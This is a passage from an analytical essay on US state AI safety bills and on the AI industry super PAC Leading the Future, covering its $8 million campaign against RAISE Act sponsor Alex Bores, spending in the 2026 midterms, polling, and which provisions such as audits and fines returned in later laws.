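Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025, eleven months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so it had no effect on that bill. It had existed for only a few weeks before the September cuts to SB 53. Its election spending came after legislators had settled every edit in the table, so only the threat of that spending could have influenced them through elections.

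The group's chosen example was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, who was running for Congress. In November 2025, while his bill was still waiting for the governor's signature, CNBC reported that the group would target him. The group called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

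Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and helped to persuade other candidates not to oppose the industry. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by about 35 per cent to 39.

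It is hard to credit the super PAC with that result. Groups that favoured AI safety rules spent more than $19 million on Bores's side. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, of Hochul, for whom he had been director of policy, and of Michael Bloomberg, who gave at least $10 million. Bloomberg's and Leading the Future's money together about equalled the money on Bores's side. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when the super PAC entered the race to 31 per cent the day before the vote. The attacks made him nationally known and attracted money to his campaign. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either AI company.

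If the campaign against Bores was meant to deter legislators elsewhere, they did not respond as intended. The Illinois House unanimously passed its audit requirement during the campaign, and Governor Pritzker signed it 13 days after the primary. Sherrod Brown, the original example, won a Senate seat in November.

Both sides can claim a victory from the general election results. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener. Leading the Future's success rate is higher mainly because many of its candidates had safe seats. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*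 that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in competitive races backed losers.

The groups had noticed the risk before the vote. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By June, Leading the Future had softened its language since its attack on the RAISE Act and was calling for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", although such a framework could also remove the state laws the group disliked.

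### What voters were asked

Public opinion is unlikely to have caused the lighter bills, because the available polls lean the other way. The Public Press reported that the advocacy group TechEquity found in 2025 that 70 per cent of Californians supported strong AI laws. It did not give the question, though, and people who have not read a rule could consider almost any rule "strong". In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but a voter who believes that may have no view on whether the highest fine should be $1 million or $10 million.

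The worry measured by polls of this kind is often about issues these bills don't address. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had criticised SB 1047, told Transformer that the average American was not longing for mandatory disclosures about biological risk. The article suggested that people cared more about jobs and chatbots that harm teenagers. If so, legislators who gave up an audit clause in 2025 had little reason to fear voters, whereas companies were paying close attention.

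The midterms may have changed that calculation. Democrats in several states campaigned against data centres and the technology industry, and Bores said after the results that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also credits national conditions that strongly disfavoured Republicans, under which many of these candidates would have won anyway.

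### The controls that came back

Critics do not seem to have convinced legislators that audits were a bad idea, since audits returned in a later bill. California dropped them in September 2025, and ten months later Illinois had enacted them, with a start date two years earlier than the one California's drafters had deleted. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House is also hard to explain if the objections to auditing had been persuasive. It seems likelier that California's drafters gave up audits to get a bill signed, and that Illinois faced a different bargain.

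The lower fines have lasted better. Illinois adopted the same maximums and revenue threshold as New York. No state has enacted a ban on unsafe release or a new right to sue over a catastrophe. Other legislatures now start from the narrower California text, which is easier to copy than to change. The opponents' success in September 2025 was therefore greater than it seemed at the time, because in effect it also shaped later bills.

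How long the critics' successes last may depend on the arguments that won them. Legislators keep the thresholds because the burden on small companies is a lasting concern and thresholds address it. Newsom's objection that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis was about what was known in 2024, and it weakens as evidence accumulates. After the break-ins of July 2026, the sponsors of federal stop orders had an actual event to cite, which the drafters of SB 1047 never had.

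The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act could secure some of the gains made by opponents of state rules, but the bill would also bring back audits. If Representative Trahan's revised version prevailed, the template could change again.

A stop order or a permit requirement would also give the free-speech critics their first real opportunity, because a company that the government ordered to withhold a model could make their argument in court. There is no record of that argument influencing the edits of 2024 and 2025, when the bills mostly left the decision to release with the developer.
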